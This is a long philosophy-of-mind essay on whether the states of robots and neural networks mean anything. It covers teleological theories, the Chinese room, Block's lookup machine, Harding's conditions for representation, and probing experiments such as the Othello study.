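In 1987 Davidson described a more extreme case, in which lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact physical copy of a man. This Swampman walks home, greets the man's friends and seems to talk sensibly. But he has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so on theories like Millikan's his states have no functions and therefore no content. Many philosophers think this refutes such theories, since Swampman would answer questions as well as the original man would.

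In *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, Lalor (1998) explains why defenders of historical theories are not persuaded. Suppose the man is having a heart attack when the lightning strikes. Something is wrong with his heart, because hearts are supposed to pump blood. Swampman has an identical organ, but nothing has given it a function, so it is hard to see how it could be malfunctioning. Similarly, if nothing determines what Swampman's visual system is supposed to do, it can't get anything wrong, and a state that can't be right or wrong has no content.

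Lalor nevertheless thinks that Swampman would acquire content almost at once. If a fly buzzes around him, he waves at it and follows it with his eyes, and he keeps doing so only because the fly is there. By then his states are about the fly. But if something moved him to a different planet every instant, before he could finish looking at anything, his states would not be about anything.

Unlike Swampman, copies of a trained network inherit functions from the original, because companies copy the network for what it learned to do. A chick's wings likewise have a function before it has ever flown. The counterpart of Swampman would be a file of random numbers that happened to match the trained weights exactly. The two files would produce the same outputs, but on Millikan's theory only the trained network's states would mean anything. The random file could acquire functions later if people trained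 it further or kept it because its answers were useful.

How serious this objection is depends on what we want content for. We can predict what a network will do next without knowing where its weights came from. But we need some standard to say that it has made a mistake, and the random file at first has none apart from its users' wishes. History therefore seems to matter for identifying mistakes, which is awkward if nobody has kept a record of the training.

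### Harnad's dictionary and two robots

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed a version of the problem for AI. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads only to more symbols, so the learner never finds out what any of them stands for. Harnad thought programs that only manipulate symbols are in the same position. The *symbol grounding problem* is how such symbols could have meaning in their own right, and not just for the people who read them.

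His solution was to connect the most basic symbols to the senses. A neural network could learn to recognise horses and stripes, and the system could then define a zebra as a striped horse without having seen a zebra. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that this only links symbols to sensory states, and doesn't explain what makes those states about anything. Register T, for example, is connected to a sensor, but that connection doesn't settle whether it means obstacles, shadows or darkness.

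Deb Roy's group at the MIT Media Laboratory built robots that connect words to action as well as to the senses. Roy (2005), in *Semiotic Schemas*, requires that a robot's grounded belief about a cup be caused by the cup and support predictions about what will happen if the robot acts on it. Roy (2007), in *A Mechanistic Model of Three Facets of Meaning*, applies this approach to Ripley, a tabletop robot arm with a gripper and two small cameras. Ripley's program represents a cup as a set of expectations, for example that the cameras will find a coloured patch at a certain place and that the gripper will touch something there.

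In one typical session, a person told Ripley that there was a red cup on its left. Ripley added a cup to its record of the table, although it couldn't see one. When the person asked how big the cup was, Ripley answered that it had no idea. When asked to look left, it found the cup and reported that it was small. It tried three times to pick the cup up, but the cup was too slippery, so it recorded the failure and said "sorry".

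By Roy's standard, Ripley's belief was not directly grounded until Ripley looked. Because speech and vision updated the same record, Ripley could check what it heard against what it saw. Unlike the delivery robot, it could also detect some of its own errors. For example, if it mistook a shadow for a cup and tried to pick it up, its gripper would close on nothing.

However, Ripley's designers had decided in advance how it should respond to such failures. It might delete an object from its record if it couldn't touch it, or revise its estimate of the object's weight or slipperiness if it couldn't lift it. Roy acknowledges that people designed many of the structures in these systems by hand and mainly used machine learning to adjust settings. On a theory that requires learning, most of Ripley's representations would therefore get their content from its designers.

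Paul Cohen's group at the University of Massachusetts wanted robots to acquire meanings with less human help. In *Natural Semantics for a Mobile Robot*, Cohen and Beal (1999) complain that people assign the meanings in most AI programs, and that only people can check whether the results make sense. Their robot had wheels, a gripper, a few simple actions and a drive to explore. It recorded about forty sensor values ten times a second, and a program grouped stretches of the record with similar patterns. Some groups matched events that people would recognise, such as bumping into a wall.

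Cohen, Oates and colleagues, in *Robot Baby 2001*, judge whether these groups are meaningful to the robot by part of Dretske's later theory. A state has to indicate something outside the system, and the system has to use what the state indicates to decide what to do. They set aside Dretske's further condition that the state acquire this role through learning. The groups produced by one method passed the test, because the robot learned how likely each action was to lead from one pattern to another, used these probabilities to make plans, and planned more reliably as it gained experience. Another method produced similar groups, but the robot never used them, so Cohen and colleagues don't call them meaningful to it.

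Even the useful patterns left out a lot. The pattern for rolling past a cup contained nothing that stood for the cup, so the robot could not have used it to obey an instruction to turn towards the cup. Cohen and Beal likewise write that their robot knew how its sensors reacted to hitting a wall but had "no concept of wall".

Tim Oates went further with a program that learned words from recorded speech. The program represented the meaning of "square" by how likely someone is to use the word for an object, given its ratio of height to width. The likelihood is highest when the ratio is near 1. A robot could use what the program learned to respond to spoken commands. Oates supplied the rules for picking out objects rather than having the program learn them. These robots learned which patterns were useful for action, and in Oates's case what some words applied to, but they did not learn that the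 world contains separate things.

### Models trained on text

A language model that learns only from text cannot test its beliefs by handling objects. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller compared such a model to a highly intelligent octopus that listens in on telegraph messages between two people stranded on different islands. The octopus learns which signals usually follow which, then cuts the cable and starts answering one person in place of the other. It has never come across a coconut, and Bender and Koller thought it had no way to connect the word with the object.

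Mandelkern and Linzen reply that words can refer to things the speaker knows hardly anything about. Their example is Luke, a student who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which wrongly credits him with proving that arithmetic is incomplete. If Luke repeats this, he says something false about Peano, although the only substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Kurt Gödel. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they would say nothing about anyone. Luke refers to Peano because he picked up the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano. A language model gets the name from text with the same history, so on this view its words refer too if it belongs to the linguistic community. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether it does.

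*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) counters that a speaker has to intend to use a borrowed name as other people do, a requirement that goes back to the philosopher Saul Kripke. Mandelkern and Linzen anticipated this objection, pointing out that young children refer to things without thinking about linguistic communities, so any such intention must be very undemanding. But even an undemanding intention is an internal state with content, and the history of the word "Peano" doesn't explain how an activation vector could be an intention to use it.

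Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that an internal state of a language model can be about something in the world if it carries information about that thing and learning or selection favoured it for doing so. They think models can easily meet the first condition. People write about things they have dealt with, so text carries second-hand information about those things. Most people's thoughts about enriched uranium also rely on second-hand information.

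It is harder to show that learning favoured a state because it carried information about the world. Williams imagines that Poland has moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone has heard. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would be wrong if its task were to name the capital, but right if its task were to predict what people write. In initial training, language models learn only to predict the next word, so predicting a common falsehood counts as a success.

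Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that later training, in which people rate a chatbot's answers partly for truth, gives the model the function of producing true statements. On their view, this training preserves internal states that help the model do so because of the information those states carry, and a false answer is a failure to perform the model's function.

But this argument faces a version of the disjunction problem. Raters reward answers that they believe, so a convincing falsehood is rewarded as much as a truth. Millikan could separate obstacles from shadows because only obstacles damaged the robot, but training doesn't penalize a falsehood that fools every rater. The argument is stronger when the reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, for example when a computer tests code that a model has written.

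In the final version of their paper, published in 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggested more tentatively that prediction alone may sometimes be enough. A model that learns only to predict legal moves in a board game may develop states that track the board, because these help it predict the next move. They don't think attaching a language model to a robot gives the model's states new content if a separate system controls the movements. Newer models such as Google's Gemini Robotics learn from images, language and movement together, so training can favour a state because it helps the robot act successfully. Such a state is much closer to T in the robot that learned to avoid collisions. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that its content may not match any human concept.

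Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that the link between representations and things is what matters, but considers the problem unsolved. Wojciech Kryszak, in a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, asks how a fine-tuned model differs from an ordinary feedback controller, which engineers also adjust until it works. He points out that a human judges what counts as success in both cases. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that simple controllers also have states with content, but they would still have to explain why the standard of success belongs to the machine and not to the engineers.

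## The view that a machine's states mean only what we take them to mean

If engineers decide what counts as success for the delivery robot, perhaps they also decide what its registers mean. Philosophers have reached this conclusion in two ways. John Searle held that people's thoughts have original content but that running a program gives a machine none. On his view, V means that room 2 is blocked only because people take it to mean that, just as ink on a shopping list means milk. Frances Egan holds that content is a gloss theorists add to a computational theory, whether the theory is about a brain or a machine.

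### The Chinese room

Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) discusses programs that Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. When asked whether he ate it, people say he didn't, although the story never mentions this. Schank's programs could give similar answers because they contained general information about restaurants. Searle used the name *strong AI* for the view that a good enough program of this kind would literally understand the story.

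Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English for which symbols to hand back in response to which others. He recognises the symbols only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside are giving him a story and questions about it, and he is giving them answers. If the rules are good enough, his answers look just like a native speaker's. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese.

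Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, sets out the argument in steps:

1. Computer programs are purely formal. They specify what to do with symbols without referring to what the symbols mean.
2. Human minds have contents.
3. Manipulating symbols by their form is not the same as having contents, and is not enough for having them.
4. Therefore, running a program is not the same as having a mind, and is not enough for having one.

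Searle supported premise 3 with the Chinese room. He added that brains cause minds, so anything else that caused a mind would need causal powers at least equal to a brain's. He thought a machine made of silicon chips might have such powers, but that running the right program wouldn't be enough to provide them. A computer simulation of digestion doesn't digest pizza, and he saw no reason to expect a simulation of thought to think.

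Searle held that any content a computer seems to have exists only in the minds of its programmers and users. He imagined getting bored in his Chinese room and deciding to treat the symbols as chess moves, while someone at the window reads them as stock-market predictions. He thought nothing about the symbols themselves would make one of these readings correct.

### The systems reply and the robot reply

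Many critics answered that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and the paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. They deny that the man's ignorance supports premise 3. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. Searle argued that the whole system would then be inside the man, who still wouldn't understand Chinese.

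If Searle memorized the rules in his Chinese room thought experiment, a critic could say that a separate subsystem inside him understood Chinese. Searle objected that the only reason to believe this is that the subsystem has the right inputs, outputs and program, and whether these are enough for understanding is the point in dispute. He also thought this reasoning would credit his stomach with understanding, since someone could describe digestion as information processing.

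Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, compares Searle's Chinese room to a computer that runs two programs at once. The man's brain and the marks on the paper have different causal organisations, so there could be two minds. If so, the man speaks for only one of them when he says that he understands no Chinese. Searle therefore can't use the man's answer to rule out that the other mind understands Chinese, though the argument doesn't show that it does.

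Another group of critics proposed putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs. They can accept all of Searle's premises, because they claim only that a machine with the right connections to the world has more than a program. Searle noticed this concession and answered by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera, and some of those he hands back move the arms, but he doesn't know this. He concluded that neither he nor the robot has any thoughts about what is in front of the camera.

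This answer works well against anyone who expects the camera to teach the man what the symbols mean. It is weaker against causal and teleological theories, which say that a state's content depends on causal links or a history that nothing inside the system has to know about. If they are right, it matters no more that the man doesn't know about the camera than that a neuron doesn't know about the eye. Searle would still reject any such theory if it gave beliefs to a thermostat, because he thought the study of mind had to start from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't.

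### The luminous room

Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, reject premise 3. They agree with Searle that the room doesn't understand Chinese, but they don't think he can know from this example that no manipulation of symbols could ever produce content. They imagine someone using a parallel argument against James Clerk Maxwell, who suggested in 1864 that light consists of electromagnetic waves:

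1. Electricity and magnetism are forces.
2. What is essential to light is luminance.
3. Forces are not the same as luminance, and are not enough for it.
4. Therefore, electricity and magnetism are not the same as light, and are not enough for it.

Maxwell's critic could support the third step by pointing to a man who waves a magnet in a dark room. The magnet produces electromagnetic waves, but the room stays dark because the man moves the magnet too slowly, by a factor of about 10¹⁵, to produce visible ones. The critic's premise was false, and people found this out by studying light and electromagnetism, not by consulting their intuitions about dark rooms.

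Searle replied that physics explains how electromagnetic waves cause the effects of light, whereas formal symbols have no causal powers except to bring about the next step of the program. A computer's hardware can have other effects, but according to strong AI the hardware doesn't matter. He regarded premise 3 as a logical truth that no research could overturn.

But this leaves out a third possibility, that content depends on a machine's causal organisation. This is the pattern in which its parts affect one another when it runs a program. It is more than an abstract program, but it does not require any particular material, and silicon chips and neurons might both have it. Chalmers finds it plausible, though not obvious, that minds depend on causal organisation.

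The Churchlands also thought that neural networks would escape Searle's argument because they transform patterns of activity instead of applying rules to symbols. Searle responded by imagining a gymnasium full of people who speak only English, each doing the work of one part of a network. The Churchlands pointed out that no single neuron understands English either, and that simulating a brain this way would take about 10¹⁴ people, more than the population of 10,000 Earths. Searle's better argument was that one man with a rule book can compute, step by step, anything that a parallel network can. A patient enough person could calculate all of a language model's activation vectors by hand. So if the Chinese room refutes the claim that Schank's programs understood stories, it also refutes the claim that a language model understands them solely because of the computation it performs.

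### Whether a rock can run a program

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle argues that even whether a computer is running a program depends on an observer, though he had earlier accepted that computers really do run programs. He claims that, on the textbook definition of computation, the wall behind him is running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules matches the program's structure. If he is right, functional role can't determine what a machine's states mean, because a large enough wall would have states with all the same roles.

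Hilary Putnam had published a detailed argument of this kind in 1988. Chalmers goes through it using a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 and a machine that simply alternates between two states, A and B:

1. The rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because its changing surroundings keep affecting it.
2. Call the states it passes through in the first minute *s*₁, those in the second minute *s*₂, and so on up to *s*₇.
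3. Count the rock as being in A whenever it is in *s*₁, *s*₃, *s*₅ or *s*₇, and in B whenever it is in *s*₂, *s*₄ or *s*₆.
4. The rock then goes through the sequence ABABABA, exactly as the machine would.

The same method works for any other machine that takes no input. Chalmers replied that the method captures only what happened on one occasion. A system runs a program only if it *would* also have made the right changes in other circumstances. When the delivery robot hits a crate in room 2, V changes to 1, and if the crate had been in room 3, W would have changed instead. Putnam's labelling of the rock doesn't cover what would have happened in other circumstances. It doesn't even guarantee that A leads to B, since a kick at 12:03 might have put the rock into a state that belongs to neither group.

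Chalmers then showed that his reply needed strengthening. A rock that contains a reliable clock and a dial that stays where it is set can be labelled so that it would make all the right changes for any machine without input. Requiring the system to respond to input excludes the rock but still allows other odd cases. One machine might always output 0, while another checks whether its input is a prime number and then outputs 0 either way. With a dial and a record of its inputs added, the first machine also counts as checking whether the number is prime.

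Chalmers therefore required separate parts of the program's state to correspond to separate parts of the physical system. Each part must change as the program specifies for every combination of states, including combinations that never occur. The delivery robot passes this test because its registers are physically separate and the engineers can set them in any combination. A contrived system could also pass if each part kept a record of the earlier states of all the parts, but it would soon become impossibly large. With three parts, the records would grow by a factor of 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, in 100 steps. Chalmers thought such a system still should not count, but he left open which further condition would exclude it.

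Bishop's *Counterfactuals cannot count* defends a weaker form of Putnam's result against Chalmers. One reason to doubt the appeal to counterfactuals is that it gives importance to machinery that does nothing during a particular run. Chalmers mentions Tim Maudlin's argument that blocking an idle connection could hardly change a system's conscious experience. But this seems less of a problem for content, since what V means may well depend on what would have set it.

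Searle accepted that a stricter definition of computation, with causal relations between states, could probably exclude the wall. He still thought that physical states are computational only relative to someone who interprets them. Chalmers replies that we choose which of a system's programs to describe, but not which programs it runs. He seems right about the delivery robot, because its wiring determines how V affects its movements, but this doesn't settle whether V is about rooms.

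### What interpretation adds to an adding machine

Robert Cummins's *Interpretational Semantics* uses an adding machine to explain what we learn by interpreting a device. Physically, the machine links sequences of button presses to displays. Addition links numbers, which are not physical states of anything. The machine adds because we can interpret its buttons and displays as numbers in such a way that the display always comes out as the sum. If *g* is the function from button presses to displays, and *I* is the interpretation, then:

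*g*(*x*) = *y* if and only if +(*I*(*x*)) = *I*(*y*)

Cummins compares an adding machine to London's Tower Bridge. The lower span is the physical process from button presses to display, the upper span is addition, and the towers connecting them are the interpretation.

Suppose archaeologists dig up a machine that they know from documents to be an adding machine. They can turn its handle and watch its parts move, but they can't use it to add until they find an interpretation on which its movements represent sums. They could fully explain every movement in physical terms before finding that interpretation. The interpretation lets them see that the movements are a way of adding.

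The interpretation also has to fit the machine. If someone swaps the labels on the 2 and 3 buttons, pressing "2 + 2" produces 6, because the button marked 2 now represents three, whatever users believe. Likewise, a data structure that a programmer intends to represent an opponent's bridge hand may fail to do so if the program doesn't work. So on Cummins's account we can be wrong about what a machine's states represent.

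More than one interpretation can fit, though. The equation still holds if every button and display stands for twice its usual number, because 2*n* + 2*m* = 2(*n* + *m*). Cummins thought representation is relative to a target, as it is in science. One set of equations may model two different systems, and in his view it makes no sense to ask which one they really represent. He distinguished this kind of representation from the content of thoughts.

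### Egan's gloss

Egan takes a similar view of theories of the brain. She separates a state's *mathematical content*, which belongs to the theory itself, from its *cognitive content*, which is what we would normally say the state is about. In one of her examples, a theory of how people reach for things, part of the mechanism subtracts the position of the hand from the position of the target to get the movement required. If the hand is at (10, 5) and a cup is at (30, 25), the result is (20, 20). A sailor who knows where his ship and some buried treasure are, relative to his home port, can use the same subtraction to set a course. The inputs represent vectors in both cases, but they represent hands and cups only when the mechanism helps someone to reach.

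Egan imagines a visual device called Visua to show how cognitive content depends on our interests. On Earth, its states correlate with the edges of objects. On another planet, where light behaves differently, the states of an identical device correlate with shadows, and this helps creatures there see. A textbook for both planets says that the device represents "edgedows", a category that covers both edges and shadows. This description is just as accurate, but readers on Earth find the book harder to use. Egan thinks "edge" is the better word on Earth because it helps answer the questions people there ask.

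Egan thinks this takes nothing away from computational explanations of seeing or reaching, because they never depended on cognitive content. Such an explanation consists of the mathematical function, how the mechanism computes it, and facts about the environment, such as that sharp changes in brightness often occur at the boundaries of objects. Together these explain why the device usually helps us see, and they predict what it will do where it doesn't. The gloss connects this explanation to the original question of how people see.

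The gloss also allows for errors. In poor light, Visua may respond to a shadow as it normally responds to an edge. Its computation is correct, but it has failed at the task of seeing, so we say that it has misrepresented the shadow. Similarly, if V is still at 1 after a porter removes the crate, that counts as an error when we are explaining how the robot makes deliveries, even though the wiring has worked as it always does.

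Egan's case depends partly on other theories failing to give states a single content. In a comment on Gualtiero's blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, she pointed out that whatever natural relation connects a mental state to cows also connects it to stages of cows and undetached cow parts. Dan Ryder replied that the best explanation of why a visual system evolved mentions whole objects, and that anyone who denies this will have trouble with the rest of science too. Kenneth Aizawa objected that this doesn't settle every case. Primates may have evolved to see red, roundish things because these are usually fruit, but it is still unclear whether their visual states represent the fruit or only its colour and shape.

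Someone also has to write the gloss, and that person's thoughts must already be about edges or rooms. Egan doesn't deny that people have such thoughts. She argues that a theory meant to explain how such thoughts are possible would fail if it assumed states that already had original content. This requirement is reasonable, but it leaves the theorist's own thoughts unexplained.

### Meaning that needs no reader

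Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, draws a related distinction between *inherited* and *autonomous* meaning. Words on a page have inherited meaning because, on Block's view, a reader understands them by translating them into the representations the brain uses. At least some of the brain's representations need no such translation, so their meaning is autonomous. Block complains that Searle says only that autonomous meaning arises from the causal powers of the brain, and wants a theory to explain what both kinds of meaning are and whether one really depends on the other.

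Block treats his distinction as the same as Searle's, but the two may differ in machines, because where a state's meaning came from is a separate question from whether the state needs a reader. When the engineers print out the value of V, somebody has to read the printout, but inside the robot V turns the wheels without anyone reading it. So if V is a representation at all, it works more like a brain state than like a word on a page, even if its content came from the engineers.

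### Whether human content is derived too

Dennett attacked the idea that people have original content. He imagined someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and arranges to hibernate until 2401. The sleeper builds a robot to protect the hibernation capsule, and it can find energy, avoid danger and make its own plans. It may have to form alliances with other people's robots, and it could pursue projects the sleeper would never have approved. If artefacts can have only derived content, all the robot's plans and beliefs get their content from the sleeper's purposes.

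Dennett thought that people are in the same position. Natural selection built our bodies and brains in ways that preserved our genes, so we are artefacts of a kind too. Nanay (2006) quotes his conclusion that "our intentionality is highly derived", just as a robot's is. He also thought that we can't settle hard cases by asking what natural selection intended, because it has no intentions. On his view, if two accounts of what a brain state is for fit equally well, no further fact makes one of them correct.

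This argument works best against someone who thinks that a state can't have original content if something else designed the system it belongs to. But Searle accepted that an artefact could think if it had the right causal powers, so he could say that brains produce original content however they came to exist.

*Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) distinguishes four claims in Dennett's discussion: that people lack original content, that they have only derived content, that there is no distinction between the two, and that original content doesn't exist. It argues that he establishes none of these for the contents of thoughts. The claims are also hard to reconcile, since the second assumes the distinction that the third denies.

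Whether a person's thoughts have derived content depends on what "derived" means. A drinks machine's states get their content from people who already have thoughts about coins. Natural selection has no thoughts, so a person's thoughts could owe their content to evolution and still be original, in the sense that no user or designer gave it to them. Ruth Millikan agrees with Dennett that natural selection is important, but in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind* she traces their disagreement about meaning to his view that we can identify natural purposes only by adopting the intentional stance. Because he holds that view, he thinks there is always some freedom in how we interpret those purposes.

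If a history without an interpreter can give people original content, it might do the same for machines. Fred Dretske, replying to Dennett, thought the sleeper's robot could not have original content when it was first built, but could acquire some by learning during its years of service.

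## What a state must carry and do to count as meaning something

For interpretationists such as Dennett, a system has beliefs if its behaviour makes sense as a believer's. Causal and teleological theorists also consider what goes on inside it. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes an imaginary machine on which the two groups would disagree, because it would talk like a person while doing almost no processing.

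### A machine that looks up every answer

Block was writing about the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Judges are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about two hundred lines that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

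Block therefore left out the judge and considered the view that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone might type. By "intelligence" he meant thought or reason, not cleverness. This view avoids the usual objections to behaviourism, since someone who is paralysed or pretends to be stupid still has the capacity.

His machine would have it too:

1. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour.
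2. A huge team of programmers lists every one of these in which one side always replies sensibly. They might decide on the replies by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
3. When someone types sentence A, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types out its second sentence, B.
4. When the person types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types out its fourth sentence. It carries on like this until the hour is up.

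Block thought that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of its programmers had already thought of that pun for exactly that conversation. Block compared the machine to a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. This doesn't mean that an intelligent system has to process information as people do. He allowed that programmers could build a machine with intelligence of its own, for example by giving it general ways of learning and solving problems. He said the lookup machine's processing lacked the necessary "richness", but admitted he couldn't say much about what it was.

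Block's argument about intelligence also matters for content. Suppose someone tells the machine that the key is in the chest, and ten minutes later asks where the key is. The machine replies, "In the chest," just by finding the next line of a script. It has no state that does the same job in every conversation where the key matters, yet an interpreter who judges only by behaviour will credit it with a belief about the key.

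The delivery robot could have a similar double. If we record only whether the front switch closes in each room, a hundred room visits have 2¹⁰⁰ possible histories, or about 10³⁰. A robot that stored a separate movement for each history could move exactly as the original does without having anything that corresponds to register V.

### How a behaviourist can answer

One objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block cites an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words, and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains a hundred such sentences, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the objection doesn't help someone who wants to define intelligence by behaviour, because a definition has to give the right answer about merely possible machines too.

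Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts this reply but defends a slightly weaker claim, that behaviour can show beyond reasonable doubt that a machine isn't using a table. His model is a kind of proof in computer science, in which someone becomes almost certain of a claim by asking random questions. Suppose a machine has a general capacity for conversation if it would do well in at least half of all possible tests. We give it *k* tests chosen at random, and it does well in more than three quarters of them. If it lacked the general capacity, then:

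P(doing this well by luck) < e^(−*k*/16)

This is about 1 in 500 for a hundred tests and 1 in 10²⁷ for a thousand. The size of a lookup table also grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, so a long enough conversation rules out a table even under a very generous limit on how much a machine can store.

Shieber makes a good case that behaviour can be strong evidence about processing. Block could agree, because he was asking what intelligence is, not how to detect it. He points out that anyone who requires a machine to avoid an exponential explosion has already set a condition on what happens inside it. Shieber reports that Dennett, who is less willing to compromise, thinks Turing's test is strong enough as it stands and has little patience with imaginary counterexamples.

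*On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) questions whether the table would be mindless, and objects to the way Block's programmers write it. If people act out every reply in advance, the intelligence is obviously theirs. But a computer could produce the table automatically by optimising a program that models a human mind. Anyone who thinks the original program has mental states would then have to explain how optimising it removed them. One explanation is that the original program reused the same states in different conversations, whereas the optimised version has only a separate entry for each conversation. To develop this explanation, we need a test for whether a system has states that it reuses in this way.

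### Three conditions on a representation

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes such a test for neural networks. She divides a network at one layer. The earlier part turns an input into an activation vector, and the later part turns the vector into an output. The network has a task, which consists of a set of inputs and a measure of how good its outputs are. Its vectors represent some property of the inputs, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, if they meet three conditions:

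- *Information:* the vectors carry information about the property.
- *Use:* the network uses this information to perform its task.
- *Misrepresentation:* a vector could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

The information condition comes from causal theories of content such as Dretske's. The use condition is common to functional-role theories and to teleological theories such as Millikan's, which focus on the mechanisms that use a state. The misrepresentation condition reflects the requirement that a theory of content allow for error, a requirement that teleological theories are meant to meet. Harding considers the conditions building blocks that philosophers with different theories can adapt, rather than a complete definition. Her main example is Shea's theory, in which a state's correlation with something in the world must help explain the system's success.

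To test for information, researchers train a probe, which in the simplest case multiplies each number in the vector by a weight and adds up the results:

P(property present) = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*)

Here *x* is the activation vector, *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. The function σ turns any number into a probability. For the imaginary network that read about doors, the probe might learn the weights (0, −4, 0) with *b* = 0. The probe's probability that the door is blocked is then 0.99 for the vector (0.9, −1.3, 0.2) and 0.01 for (0.9, 1.1, 0.2).

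Harding uses a probe's average loss to estimate how much information the vectors carry about a property. If *Z* is the property, *h* is the vector and *H* measures uncertainty in bits, the information is *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *h*). When half the doors are blocked, we start with 1 bit of uncertainty. If the probe's average loss is 0.2 bits, at most 0.2 bits remain once we know the vector, so the vector carries at least 0.8 bits.

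The other two conditions require interventions. Researchers *ablate* a property by changing the vector so that probes become less certain about it. If this makes the network's output worse, the network was using the information. They *correct* a property by changing the vector so that the probes' predictions move closer to the truth. If this makes the output better, the original vector misrepresented the property. In one of Harding's examples, a network wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has represented "waltzes" as a verb. If that's right, changing the vector to indicate a noun should make the network more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

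Both interventions must change nothing else, which is difficult because one vector carries information about many properties. In "The man with the children waves at us", the verb is singular because "man" is. Suppose researchers remove the information about which nouns are singular, and the network no longer rates "waves" as more likely than "wave". This result may show that the network was using that information. But the removal may also have scrambled the network's record of the sentence's structure, so that it can no longer identify which noun goes with the verb. Harding therefore requires probes for other properties to give nearly the same results before and after each intervention.

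We can run these tests on the delivery robot by hand. If the engineers set V at random, the robot hits more crates or misses more deliveries, so it was using V. If they set V to 0 as soon as a porter removes the crate, the robot gets back to room 2 sooner. So V was misrepresenting room 2 by Harding's test, if the robot's task is to make deliveries.

Philosophers mostly accept some version of the first two conditions but disagree about the last. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops it, arguing that we don't need it to tell whether something is a representation. Chalmers regards it as a requirement on theories of content, not as something that helps determine what a state means. This is plausible, since we have to settle on a state's content before we can find an error in it.

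### Why a successful probe is not enough

Some researchers require only that a state carry information. Allen (2021), in *Neural Networks and Denotation*, counts a group of neurons as denoting a property if another model can predict the property from their activity well enough. Allen trained a small network on 633,586 chess positions to predict which piece a human player would move next, then trained probes to test what other properties they could predict from its activity.

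A simple linear probe for whether White was in check was right 95 per cent of the time, which is no better than always answering "no", because White was in check in fewer than 5 per cent of the positions. Allen therefore also reported the probe's F1 score, which is low if a probe misses most of the positive cases or raises many false alarms. It was 0.09 out of 1. Allen was more impressed by the linear probe for whether White had the stronger pieces, which was right 77 per cent of the time with an F1 score of 0.86. Always answering "yes" would have produced the same F1 score and been right about 76 per cent of the time, because White had the stronger pieces in about that share of the positions. The more complex probes did slightly better, at 81 per cent.

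Using a more powerful probe creates another problem, because the probe may work out the answer itself. The words of a sentence contain all the information needed to analyse its grammar, so a powerful enough probe could succeed on the words alone. Likewise, the lookup machine's place in its list depends on everything said so far, and a complicated enough probe could use this to work out where the key is. To avoid this, Harding allows only probes that could plausibly stand in for the way the later part of the network reads the vector. If that part is linear, the probes should be linear too. She admits that nobody has a full account of which probes qualify.

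Even a simple and accurate probe can find information that the network does not use, much as the dent in the robot's bumper carries information about the crate that the robot does not use. The survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that researchers have drawn several conclusions from successful probes, and that it is less obvious which are justified. Intervening on the network's internal state can show whether the information affects the network's output.

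### Othello and the Eiffel Tower

The best-known experiment to combine the two methods used Othello, a board game in which players place black and white discs on a grid and turn over each other's discs. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the board or the rules. They then trained probes to identify what was on each square. The probes were wrong about 2 per cent of the time, compared with about 26 per cent for probes trained on a network with random weights.

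The researchers then changed the network's activity so that the probe for a square read white instead of black, and the network predicted moves that suited the altered board. Chalmers considers this stronger evidence than probing alone that the system has an attitude whose content is the state of the board. The result is hard to explain if the network has only memorised which moves tend to follow which.

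The successful probes in this first study were nonlinear. Neel Nanda and colleagues soon found that linear probes also worked well if they classified each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. The first researchers had correctly concluded that the network kept track of the board, but they had described the squares by color, which is natural for people but matches the network's representation less closely.

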